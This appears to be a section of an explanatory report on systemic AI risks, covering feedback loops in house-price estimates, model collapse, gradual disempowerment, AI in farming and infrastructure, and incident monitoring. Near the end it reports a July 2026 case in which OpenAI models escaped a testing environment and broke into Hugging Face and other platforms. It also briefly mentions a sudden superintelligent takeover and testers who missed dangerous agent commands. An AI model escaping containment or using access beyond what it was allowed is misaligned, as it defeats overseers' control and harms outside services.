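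*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) argues that the loop itself could produce that rise. Zillow judges its accuracy by comparing its estimates with sale prices. If buyers follow the estimates, sale prices move closer to them whether or not the estimates were right. Zillow then reports more confidence, people rely on the estimates more, and the measured error falls again. In terms of the simple case, e grows over time. In the paper's model, this continues until sale prices match the estimates perfectly and bear no relation to what buyers would otherwise have paid.

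Malik and Manzoor's own measurements are far from that point. They found that raising an estimate by $10,000 added about $1,500 to the expected sale price, a reliance of 15%. They also note that after an update in June 2021, Zillow's displayed range widened from 22.7% to 24.7% although its average error had fallen from 4.4% to 3.4%. The earlier ranges may therefore have been too narrow, but they say this does not confirm their model.

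### Training on AI-generated text

Language models learn largely from web text, and language models now write a good deal of that text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes how this could degrade later models. In early model collapse, a model loses rare material from the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to that data and often has much less variety.

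Sampling alone can cause the early form. Suppose an expression appears in one sentence in 1,000, and a model learns from 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression, in which case the model may never produce it. If it doesn't, and the next model learns only from its output, the expression is permanently lost.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text generated by the previous one. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 34 for the model trained on real text and rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations trained without any of it. When each generation's training data also included a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

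In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied that developers don't normally throw away old data. They trained language models of up to 125 million parameters on short stories. Error rose when the output of each generation of models replaced the earlier stories, but not when it was added to them. Larger sets of purely synthetic stories still led to worse models, so the benefit of keeping old data did not come from volume alone.

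They also explain the difference with a simple linear model. If new data replace old, each generation adds one unit of error, so n generations add n units. If data accumulate, generation i adds 1/i² units, so the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

This is a strong objection to the idea that collapse is inevitable, but the "real" stories in the experiments came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results could not show whether the method preserves the full variety of human writing. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept old data for an image model, the model's error still rose slowly and it stopped generating details such as glasses.

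Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. The example is fair, although the survey is not neutral, since Schaeffer also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper.

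The definition of collapse matters in practice. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. Under the definition in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a large gap between the two would count as collapse even if the error stopped growing.

Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether model collapse can be avoided. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible. In November, Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved a more hopeful result for a model that estimates the average and spread of bell-shaped data. New real and synthetic data arrive together, unlabelled.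 Any fixed share of real data, however small, is enough for the estimates to become correct eventually. The share can also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a real share of 1/log t in batch t is enough, but 1/√t is not.

The error can take a long time to shrink when most of the data is synthetic. Halving the squared error of the estimated average takes about twice as much data when less than half of each batch is synthetic, but about 32 times as much when nine tenths is synthetic.

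This result is weak evidence about rare expressions, because a model fitted to a bell curve has to learn only an average and a spread. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) also shows that collapse can happen arbitrarily fast when the usual statistical assumptions fail, although its examples are artificial.

The continued improvement of leading models is evidence against the catastrophic version of model collapse. The loss of rare material remains a reasonable worry, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues call it a real threat. There would be less reason to worry if new models kept improving on minority dialects and obscure subjects while the synthetic share of the web grew. Average performance on common tasks can't settle the question, because losses would appear first in rare cases that barely affect the average.

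### How institutions could stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a much slower loop in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people can vote, choose what to buy and withdraw their support.
2. These institutions also need people to keep them running. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives it a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content.
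3. AI can take over more and more of this work, and competition favours the firms and states that let it.
4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and votes and purchases lose some of their force.
5. The losses reinforce one another. Firms that need few workers can use their wealth to influence laws and the media, for example, until people can no longer reverse the change.

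No step requires an AI system to malfunction or disobey its owner. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because governments that need little tax from their citizens are often less accountable to them. Norway, an exception, was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can keep a government accountable even when it needs less tax.

The argument would look weaker if wages, public services and political influence held up in places where AI had replaced most workers. If they fell only where unions or courts were already weak, the cause might be that weakness more than AI.

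The best published case against the third step is Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, especially where errors have serious consequences, and human work to consist increasingly of controlling AI. If they are right, institutions will still need people, though for different tasks.

Agents have become much more capable since that was written, but a capable agent does not change an organisation immediately. A more serious difficulty is that people could keep their jobs as supervisors and still have little control over what happens. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers rejected fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

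People could also use AI to defend their own interests, for instance by having it examine new laws or organise opposition to them. This would help as long as states still respected votes and property rights, but the fourth step gives a reason they might stop.

### Damage that accumulates

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who wrote *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* with Hacker and Edwards, describes another slow route to disaster in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She distinguishes a decisive pathway, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one, in which harm builds up slowly. Either could end humanity or permanently cripple civilisation, which is what makes the risk existential.

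On the accumulative pathway, AI contributes to many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. These harms interact and wear down trust and institutions. Society becomes less resilient, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose influence without such a shock, while everything appears to run smoothly.

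How often disruptions occur matters as much as their size. Suppose a country needs four months to recover from a serious disruption, such as an attack on its payment system. With one disruption a year, it has eight normal months, but with one every three months, the next always arrives before it has recovered, even if no single disruption is worse than before.

Researchers could therefore measure how quickly institutions recover from disruptions. If hospitals, banks and power companies recover as quickly as before while AI spreads, or if trouble in one sector rarely delays recovery in another, the harms are not accumulating in the way Kasirzadeh fears.

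The last step, from collapse to permanent collapse, is the hardest to defend. In *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks people could probably rebuild even after a global collapse. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, yet European civilisation continued. But the plague passed, whereas the harms on Kasirzadeh's list could continue while people tried to rebuild. Ord's view is a good reason to doubt that the outcome would be existential, but a long collapse would be terrible even if people eventually recovered.

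### Seven ways institutions can fail

Both of these arguments are hard to test because they are about whole societies. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026 led by researchers at the University of Toronto (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al.), looks at particular mechanisms. It treats government as a loop in which institutions receive information from the public, process it and report their decisions, which affect what the public does next. The draft names seven ways AI could break this loop and examines how each relates to alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. The last column of the table below suggests what evidence would count against each.

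| Failure mode | How it happens | Relation to alignment | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | People rely on similar models, so public debate has fewer ways of framing a problem | Current methods cause it | Heavy users' arguments stay as varied as other people's |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember users and try to please them harden existing views | Current methods cause it | Heavy users change their minds as often as others |
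| Congested bureaucracy | Officials receive more plausible comments and appeals than they can read | Independent of it | Backlogs stay stable as submissions rise |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content is cheap to make and expensive to check | Independent of it | Checking becomes cheaper just as quickly |
| Unauditable authority | AI decisions are too opaque and numerous for existing oversight | Unsolved alignment problems make it worse | Auditors and courts still find and correct errors |
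| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy a model also import its developer's values | Current methods cause it | Agencies can change those values or switch supplier |
| Power concentration | Institutions need less human labour and participation, so citizens lose leverage | Independent of it | Policy still follows voters' wishes where AI does most of the work |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that all seven are already visible to varying degrees, but some of their examples do not involve today's AI. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with records requests without using general-purpose AI, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff away from running elections. The case shows that officials' time is limited, but not how much AI has added to their workload. A better example is from January 2024, when calls with an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's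 voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters and led to a multistate investigation.

The first two failure modes could also be hard to refute together, because people can blame homogenisation if opinions converge and reinforcement if they polarise. Researchers would need to measure separately how varied people's arguments are and how often people change their minds.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues themselves cite the best evidence against belief reinforcement, which comes from studies finding that recommendation software had little effect compared with other influences, despite fears that it would trap users in "filter bubbles" of agreeable opinion. They argue that chatbots are different because chatbots reply to objections, adapt to one person and may remember earlier conversations. Those differences justify long-term studies, but they do not show that beliefs harden over several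 years. An assistant could instead explain an opposing view in terms its user finds persuasive, and companies might build one if customers wanted it.

If officials overwhelmed by AI-written comments used AI to read them, a biased filter would determine whose comments they see. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prefer to change how officials consult the public. Citizens could vote on short statements instead of sending in essays, or officials could consult panels of randomly chosen people, which are harder to flood.

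### What developers can fix and what depends on others

Developers have the most control over data provenance, the record of where training data came from. They can archive text that people wrote, keep some of it in every training set and watermark their models' output so that others can filter it out. They should also draw synthetic data from many sources, since *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that relying on a few makes a model more fragile. These records will have gaps, because paraphrasing weakens watermarks and, as Kolt and colleagues point out, paid data labellers sometimes hand the work to an AI model.

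Developers can also evaluate a system together with its feedback. Zillow could hide its estimates for a random tenth of homes and compare their sale prices with the rest. The comparison would measure how strongly the estimates affect prices, and the hidden homes would supply some sales that the estimates had not directly influenced. For language models, Xie and Hu recommend watching performance on rare subjects, which tends to decline early.

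A company may not want to run such tests. Malik and Manzoor note that all the corrections they considered involve showing people fewer estimates, which could reduce a website's advertising income. Regulators might ask for the tests, perhaps as part of the risk assessments that European law requires of large platforms.

Even a careful test by one company can miss the effect of the others. Suppose three websites publish price estimates, and the sale price is 100 plus 0.4 times the sum of their estimates. With one website alone, the price would settle at about 167. If all three retrain on the same sales, their combined effect is 1.2 and prices keep rising. Each company could hide some of its own estimates, measure an effect of 0.4 and correctly report that its product would be stable by itself. Someone would have to add up the three results to find the instability, and a fourth website could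 change the answer.

The slow loops also depend on what institutions reward. If an agency measures public opinion by counting comments, every campaign group has a reason to send more. When chatbots make comments easier to write, the number grows, much as rebound effects cancel some of the savings from efficient machines. Better chatbots would not solve this problem, because it could persist even if every comment they helped to write were polite, accurate and sincere. The agency could remove the incentive by consulting a random panel of citizens instead.

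## Efficiency against resilience in farms, ecosystems and infrastructure

Living systems also have feedback, and a fish stock or a soil can take decades to show the effect of how people manage it. Holling and Sundstrom explain in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* (2015) that the resilience of such systems includes the ability to change and reorganise after a disturbance. Managers who push a living system towards a single output can use up this resilience without noticing.

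### A lake managed for the largest catch

Suppose a lake can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish. When it holds x tonnes, the stock grows by 0.4x(1 − x/1,000) tonnes a year before anyone fishes. Growth is slow when few fish are left to breed and when the lake is crowded. It peaks at 100 tonnes a year, when the stock is 500 tonnes. A manager who sets a fixed yearly catch has choices like these:

| Yearly catch (tonnes) | Stock settles at | Stock collapses below | Share of the stock it can lose and still recover |
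|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 750 | 250 | 67% |
| 96 | 600 | 400 | 33% |
| 99 | 550 | 450 | 18% |
| 100 | 500 | 500 | None |

Raising the catch from 75 to 100 tonnes brings in a third more fish and removes the whole safety margin. If disease then kills a fifth of the stock, the remaining 400 tonnes grow by only 96 tonnes a year. A catch of 100 shrinks the stock by 4 tonnes in the first year and by more each year after that. The boats still land their full 100 tonnes for 21 years, so the catch records show no sign of the decline until the fish run out in the 22nd year.

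Ecologists call an abrupt and sometimes irreversible change in an ecosystem a regime shift. After some regime shifts, the ecosystem stays in its new state even when the pressure ends. The lake is a mild case, because its fish would recover if the boats stopped in time.

Efficiency and resilience do not always conflict. If the boats take a fifth of the current stock each year instead of a fixed tonnage, the catch still settles at 100 tonnes and the stock recovers from any loss short of extinction. This rule requires an annual count of the fish, which software could make much cheaper.

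Diversity protects a system in another way, but it usually lowers output in normal years. Suppose one variety of wheat yields 10 tonnes a hectare, except in one year in 20, when disease destroys it. A mixture of four varieties yields 9 tonnes without disease, and each variety has its own disease, which independently destroys that quarter of the crop one year in 20. The single variety averages 9.5 tonnes and the mixture 8.55, so software that maximises average yield will recommend the single variety. A farmer who takes this advice loses the entire harvest one year in 20, compared with about one year in 160,000 for the mixture.

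Wild species also help farms by pollinating crops, eating pests and breaking down dead matter. Galaz and colleagues write that industrial farming has produced high yields of a few crops while biodiversity, flood control and other benefits have declined. Landscapes with fewer species are also more vulnerable to a drought or a new pest, because when one species disappears, fewer others can take over its role.

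### Command and control

In *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, the ecologists Holling and Meffe (1996) argued that public agencies often bring about such losses by trying to make nature predictable. Control works at first, so an agency cuts its research and monitoring and concentrates on doing the same thing more efficiently. Industries invest as if the supply will always be steady. When the ecosystem changes unexpectedly, people demand more control. Holling and Meffe instead propose a "Golden Rule" that managers should keep the critical kinds and ranges of natural variation.

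Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, combined this argument with similar ones by James Scott and James Acheson. In simplified form, the combined theory has four steps:

1. A central authority with confident experts and little local opposition reduces a complicated system to one or two outputs it can measure.
2. It applies the same technical fix in many places, some of which the fix does not suit.
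3. To raise the chosen output, managers suppress things they do not measure, including some that the output depends on.
4. When damage appears, they treat the symptoms, because they have invested too much in the original fix to abandon it easily.

Scott's account of German forestry shows the third and fourth steps. Foresters planted a single species of conifer for timber, and the hollow trees, ants and several kinds of spider disappeared. The foresters then put up nesting boxes, had schoolchildren tend artificial ant colonies and reintroduced the spiders, but kept planting one species.

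The theory has limits. Its supporters illustrate it mostly with failures, which cannot show how often central control succeeds, and Holling and Meffe accept that controlling nature has brought great benefits. Pursuing a single target can also protect other things. The US Endangered Species Act, for example, relies partly on the idea that saving one species requires saving its habitat. Cox adds that handing control to companies or local communities does not automatically solve the problem. Companies simplify too, and communities can also treat symptoms instead of causes.

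A company that sells AI farm software has no legal authority over the land, but if thousands of farms follow its recommendations, it can spread one simplified idea of a good field as widely as any government ministry could.

### How AI could speed this up

Galaz and colleagues expect the effect to work mainly through farm size. Automation is most profitable on large farms, which gives owners a reason to enlarge their fields and grow fewer kinds of crops. Smaller farms tend to be more productive and more diverse over long periods, so a landscape could lose resilience even as each remaining farm becomes more efficient.

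*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment published by the German Informatics Society in December, places this in a wider framework with three levels. Structural conditions, such as concentrated power, weak rules, market pressure and secrecy, allow risks to develop. Amplification mechanisms, such as biased models and dependence on earlier investments, spread them. The third level is the impacts, including pollution, loss of local knowledge and cascading failures, which can strengthen the conditions that produced them. For example, farmers who have forgotten older methods become more dependent on the vendor.

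The assessment applies this framework to agriculture and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management, with two expert interviews for each. Schön and colleagues say that these six interviews illustrate the framework and cannot show how common any problem is. One author chose the papers for their literature review, which was not systematic. Much of what they list as "manifested" harm is what interviewees said could happen. The framework is therefore most useful as a list of mechanisms to investigate.

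The evidence for the separate links in the farming argument is uneven:

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| Farming for a few outputs reduces other benefits from the land | Documented, mostly from before farms used AI |
| Loss of species makes land more vulnerable to shocks | Established in ecology, though the size of the effect depends on the place |
| Automation pays best on large farms | Early economic studies |
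| AI therefore leads farmers to simplify landscapes | Conjecture from the incentives |
| Farmers who rely on AI forget local methods | A warning from one expert whom Schön and colleagues interviewed |
| Models trained on past conditions fail as ecosystems change | A sound expectation, for which Galaz and colleagues report no farm case |

The fourth link is the crucial one, and it could work the other way. Large machines suit large fields partly because a driver's time is expensive and every turn at the edge of a field wastes some. Small driverless machines could make small fields and mixed crops cheaper to work.

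Galaz and colleagues warn that the link will be hard to test, because many things besides technology affect how people use land. A good study would follow similar neighbouring farms for several years before and after some of them adopted the software, recording the number of crops, field size and nitrogen applied. Comparing users with non-users at one moment would be misleading, because large farms may adopt first and may have been simpler to begin with.

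The lake illustrates the last link. Taking a fifth of the stock each year is the best rule when the growth rate is 0.4, and software trained on decades of records would correctly learn this rule. But if warmer water lowers the rate to 0.3, the same rule reduces the stock to 333 tonnes and the annual catch to 67 tonnes, although taking a smaller share would yield 75. If the rate falls to 0.2, the rule slowly empties the lake of fish.

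### Moving a model to a new place

A model can also fail when people use it in a setting unlike the one it was trained for, as when a smallholder uses software trained on data from large farms. Galaz and colleagues call this "transfer context bias".

The first-hand evidence in the assessment by Schön and colleagues comes from waste sorting instead. A robotics researcher trained a model at one recycling plant in the United States and found that it failed at another plant nearby, where the waste was different. Conditions such as lighting can also differ between plants. The head of machine learning at a waste-robot company said it had tried to build one model for all kinds of waste everywhere, but gave up because this was costly and perhaps impossible even in principle. The company now builds separate models for unusual sites, which sometimes takes one person a week.

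This is good evidence that the problem is real and that design can deal with it, at least where errors are easy to see. If a sorting robot misidentifies the Christmas edition of a drinks bottle, the error is visible and an engineer can correct it the same day.

Errors in farming advice take much longer to find. Suppose wrong advice lowers a field's yield by 5%, while weather typically moves yields up or down by 15% from year to year. The uncertainty in an average over n harvests is 15%/√n, so it would take about 36 harvests for the loss to be twice the uncertainty. Designers can shorten this greatly by having the software leave one strip of every field under the farmer's usual methods. The strip has the same weather as the rest of the field, so comparing the two may reveal the loss within a few harvests.

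Data can also reflect the habits of the people who collected it. A biodiversity expert told Schön and colleagues that volunteers in Germany record birds mostly along roads and paths. A model trained on those records might predict that birds prefer roads.

Even a suitable model with good data can cause harm if users misread its output. Galaz and colleagues link farmers' overuse of nitrogen partly to developers' difficulty turning complex maps into clear advice. A clearer interface would help farmers who misunderstood the map.

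Some farmers may understand the harm from excess fertilizer and still apply it. Suppose an extra dose of nitrogen costs a farmer 20 and raises the expected harvest by 25, but some of it washes into a river and costs a water company 15 to remove. The farmer gains 5, but the farmer and the water company together lose 10. Better software would only help the farmer find more places where the extra dose pays. To change the decision, a government would have to limit the nitrogen or charge for the pollution.

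### When savings increase total use

Software that makes the use of a resource more efficient can increase total consumption, even when nobody misuses the software. Suppose AI cuts the water needed for each tonne of vegetables by 20%, and growers respond by producing 30% more. Total water use is then 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times what it was, a 4% increase. Output growth of 25% would be enough to cancel the saving.

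Economists call this a rebound effect. In 1865, William Jevons described an early case in which more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal. The effect can be direct, as in the vegetable example, or indirect, as when people save money and spend it on flights. It can also come from growth in the whole economy.

The size of the rebound depends on what limits production. If water makes up 5% of the cost of vegetables, saving a fifth of it lowers the cost by 1%, which will hardly lead people to eat the 25% more that would use up the saved water. But a grower with plenty of land and a fixed allowance of water can use the saved water to irrigate 25% more land, which leaves total water use unchanged.

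Schön and colleagues call rebound effects one of the best-supported mechanisms in their framework. They cite Meta, which reported that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. This is suggestive, but demand for AI was growing quickly anyway, and total electricity demand alone cannot show how much of the rise came from efficiency.

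Their oil and gas case is better evidence of what companies want from AI than of rebound, because when a company buys software to find more oil, higher output is the purpose rather than a side effect of saving. A petroleum engineer described how India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation used AI to choose three drilling sites, all of which proved productive. A climate-policy expert said that oil companies use AI to raise output and stay competitive for longer, and that some new data centres want a direct gas supply. Both experts agreed that AI can also help, for example by finding methane leaks.

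Designers can help growers produce more with each litre of water, but they can't decide what happens to the water saved. If a river authority lowers growers' allowances as their methods improve, some of that water stays in the river. Without such a limit, what happens to it depends on the market.

### Three disruptions and AI's part in them

Efficiency also removes slack from infrastructure. Three recent disruptions show how failures spread when many users depend on the same network, signal or type of control.

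In May 2021 hackers attacked some of the servers of JBS, the world's largest meat supplier. Fortune (2021) reported that JBS responded by shutting down its North American and Australian computer networks, and that its Australian plants stopped slaughtering cattle and lambs. According to *JBS recovers from cybersecurity attack* (Long, 2021), the affected American plants processed nearly a quarter of the country's beef and a fifth of its pork. Wholesale prices rose, and farms had trouble delivering livestock.

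Food Quality & Safety reported that the FBI blamed REvil, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, for the attack on JBS. OCCRP's *JBS Paid $11 Million Ransom to Russian Hackers* reports that the company paid the 11 million dollar ransom and was back at full production on June 3. JBS later said it had lost less than one day's output, according to BTW Media's *JBS made ransomware a food supply continuity question*.

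AI had no known part in this disruption. It spread because one company owned so many plants and ran them on connected systems, and it ended before shortages could build up. The case is a fair warning for farms that depend on remote software, but it provides little evidence on whether learning systems make such attacks more likely.

On May 10, 2024, a strong solar storm, later named the Gannon storm, reached Earth while farmers in the American Midwest were planting corn. It greatly increased the number of free electrons in the upper atmosphere, which distorted signals from navigation satellites. Some tractors veered off course or stopped, according to NASA.

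Farmers could not easily go back to older methods. Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA*, report that automated guidance covered 72% of planted acreage in the most recent US survey. Terry Griffin explained in *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* that the physical markers that once helped drivers keep rows straight had largely gone. A Minnesota farmer told MPR News that her planter had no switch for manual operation (*Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars*, 2026). Many farms kept planting, but without the system that shuts off individual rows to avoid sowing the same ground twice.

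Nobody counted the stopped planters, so Griffin and colleagues modelled the loss from late planting. Their estimates run from 69.6 million to 1.7 billion dollars across 12 states, depending on how many farms were vulnerable and how much the delay mattered. Both the 565 million dollars reported by Klaudt (2025) in *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?* and the billion in the MPR headline fall within this range. Griffin and colleagues call the national effect negligible, at one or two bushels an acre, though their highest estimate works out at nearly five. Affected farms lost about 17,000 dollars on average.

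AI had no known part here either, since the machines were following satellite coordinates. It may even help prevent such failures. Griffin says in *Powerful solar storms are a nightmare for farmers* that developers are working on machine vision to guide tractors when satellites fail. A tractor with both systems would be safer than one with either alone, as long as the vision software didn't also depend on the satellites.

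The power grid came through the same storm reasonably well after nearly 35 years of planning for severe solar storms. Forecasters had warned airlines and utilities but, MPR News reports, did not know how the storm would affect farms. During the last comparable storm, in 2003, fewer than 10% of industrial farm machines relied on GPS.

**The data centres.** On July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a power line in Virginia. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and tried three times from each end to reconnect it, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection worked as intended.

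Many data centres had controls that counted such faults. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that a typical control moved a centre to backup power after three faults in a minute, and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. The third fault came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at once. The total loss reached about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres. A sudden loss of demand is dangerous because it raises the grid's voltage and frequency. Operators brought the voltage back to normal, and there was no blackout.

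A larger loss followed on July 22, 2026. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighbouring states, one ordinary fault caused data centres to cut their demand by 2,970 megawatts. This was the start of a cascade in the strict sense, because the cut raised the voltage, which caused other data centres to drop a further 1,099 megawatts. Demand across PJM's grid fell by almost 4%, and operators took nine minutes to bring the balance between supply and demand back within permitted limits.

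AI's part in both events was indirect. The controls followed fixed rules, and neither account gives the share of computers running AI. But the growth of AI adds data centres, which increases the demand that can drop off the grid at the same time. Each owner had sensible reasons to protect expensive machines. As POWER Magazine points out, the trouble on the grid does not show up as a problem in a data centre's own records.

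### Who has a reason to build in slack

A resilient design keeps some capacity that looks wasteful in normal conditions, such as a manual mode on a planter or a mixture of wheat varieties. Whether anyone pays for this capacity depends largely on who is harmed when it is missing.

Farmers bear most of the loss when their tractors stop. If a storm costs a farm 17,000 dollars once every 20 years, a backup is worth up to 850 dollars a year to the farmer, so manufacturers could sell one without any new law. Yet MPR News found no widespread upgrades two years after the storm. Many farmers also thought their machines had broken. Griffin and colleagues suggest live reports of signal problems, which would save farmers from pointless repairs, but they doubt that even early warnings would prevent most of the lost production.

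The market works less well when the benefit goes to neighbours. Suppose ten farms could each plant a strip of wildflowers at a cost of 10, and the insects each strip supports would be worth 2 to each of the ten farms. A farmer who plants alone loses 8. If all ten plant, each gains 10. Software that advises each farm separately will correctly recommend against planting, so the farms would need an agreement, a payment scheme or a land-use rule to get the strips planted.

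Such rules can repeat the mistakes that Holling and Meffe describe. A law that required farms to plant the same flowers in every district would suit some places badly, whereas a payment for the number of wild species on a farm would let people choose their own methods. Enforcement may be a bigger problem than wording. Galaz and colleagues note that neither governments nor international bodies have stopped the loss of ecosystems, so existing environmental law can't be relied on to contain new risks from AI.

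Schön and colleagues make four proposals:

- Developers should have to assess environmental and systemic risks, and weigh them against the benefits to society, before they release a model, deploy it widely or build major infrastructure.
- Independent checks should replace companies' own reports.
- A global framework should treat AI as infrastructure with effects on the whole planet, and keep its growth within environmental limits.
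- The public should have more access to data, models and infrastructure, and more say in how companies develop and use them.

Their waste case supports the second proposal most strongly. The company's expert said no standard covers how accurately AI sorts waste, and worried that a vendor could sell plant owners a scanner that approves whatever they want to burn. An independent inspector could test such a scanner with a known sample. The first proposal would be harder to carry out, because a developer can't easily predict how millions of customers will respond to lower costs. The third sets a goal but doesn't specify which institution would enforce it.

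The power grid is the clearest case for a common technical standard. The problem is specific, engineers can test for it, and most of the risk falls on people outside the data centre. Data centre owners could set their controls to stay connected through brief faults. Grid companies could also wait longer between attempts to reconnect a line, so that three faults would not fall within one minute. However, this would delay power for other customers, and it would not have prevented the 2026 event, which began with a single fault.

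NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, published its findings on the first event in January 2025. In July 2026 federal regulators ordered it to produce enforceable rules by the end of the year, and the larger event happened six days later. A draft covering computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts from high-voltage lines passed its final ballot in October, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent the regulators separate proposals in November. But the first standards will not require data centres to stay connected through a fault. PJM expects that requirement in 2027, three years after the first event.

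## Monitoring deployed systems and reporting incidents

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence about a system's use and effects after release. Many systemic harms appear only then, often in records that the developer does not keep. Similarly, the controls at each data centre that dropped off the grid had worked correctly, and engineers worked out what had happened from the grid's records.

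Suppose a benefits office can decide 1,000 appeals a week and receives 900. A company releases an assistant that helps people write valid appeals, and every 100 users send one extra appeal a week. With 5,000 users, the office receives 950 appeals and keeps up. With 20,000, it receives 1,100, and the backlog grows by 100 a week. Testers could have checked thousands of draft appeals before release, found every one accurate, and still missed this problem, because the backlog depends on how many people later use the assistant. It also depends on how many people use similar products. If two companies have 8,000 users each, the office could handle the extra appeals from either assistant alone, but together they raise the total to 1,060.

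Testers can also miss a fault simply because it is rare. A fault that occurs once in a million uses has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in 100,000 trials, but it will occur about ten times a day in a product used ten million times a day. More trials would help testers find this fault, but would reveal the backlog only if the testers also simulated the office and guessed the number of users correctly.

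### What to record and who can see it

| Record | Who usually has it | What it would show about the appeals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | The developer | More people are using one assistant for appeals | Rival products, and what happens after users send an appeal |
| Incidents | The company, a regulator or a public database | Probably nothing, since no appeal is faulty | Harm that involves no distinct event |
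| Shared dependencies | Each organisation, for its own direct suppliers | Whether both assistants run on the same model | Whether the dependence does any harm |
| Effects on third parties | The office and the people waiting | The growing backlog | The cause |

Unless someone combines the office's records of the harm with the developers' records of the cause, the office may simply conclude that more people are unhappy with its decisions.

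Combining records also makes it easier to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same scheduling software, and each normally has two serious errors a month. Chance typically moves that figure by about 1.4, so three errors at one hospital would be unremarkable. If an update raises the average to three everywhere, the total rises from 400 to 600, although chance would typically move it by only about 20. Someone who received all the counts would notice within a month, but would also need to know which version each hospital was running to find the cause.

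Few organisations have such a list for their suppliers' suppliers. *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* (Sharma) describes how an attacker used the release system of TanStack, an open-source software library, to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The attack affected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI found no evidence that the attack had exposed customer data, but a customer would have had to rely on the company's own account.

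### Incident databases, and why counts are not rates

Two public collections cover AI incidents in general. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, which editors review, and the OECD's monitor gathers news reports automatically. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

That increase does not show that AI became more dangerous. The number of reports is the product of three things:

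reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports

Reports can double for very different reasons:

| Situation | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share reported | Harms | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Safer product, much more use | 40 million | 50 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| More press attention | 10 million | 100 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
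| More dangerous product | 10 million | 200 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |

To tell these apart, an analyst needs figures on usage, which developers hold, and some estimate of how many harms go unreported.

Entries for the same incident can also differ in what they count. The OECD's monitor has two for a July 2026 case in which OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) mentions one victim. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds four other platforms, although OpenAI had described access to one account on each of four services. AI wrote both summaries. A tally of entries would include this case twice, and readers who relied on the second entry would overestimate the breach's reach.

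The databases are more useful as a source of leads. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at the same time, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). Four rival products would rarely fail together by chance, so a problem at a shared supplier is an obvious possibility. The entry's summary gives no cause, and someone with access to the companies' records would have to look for one.

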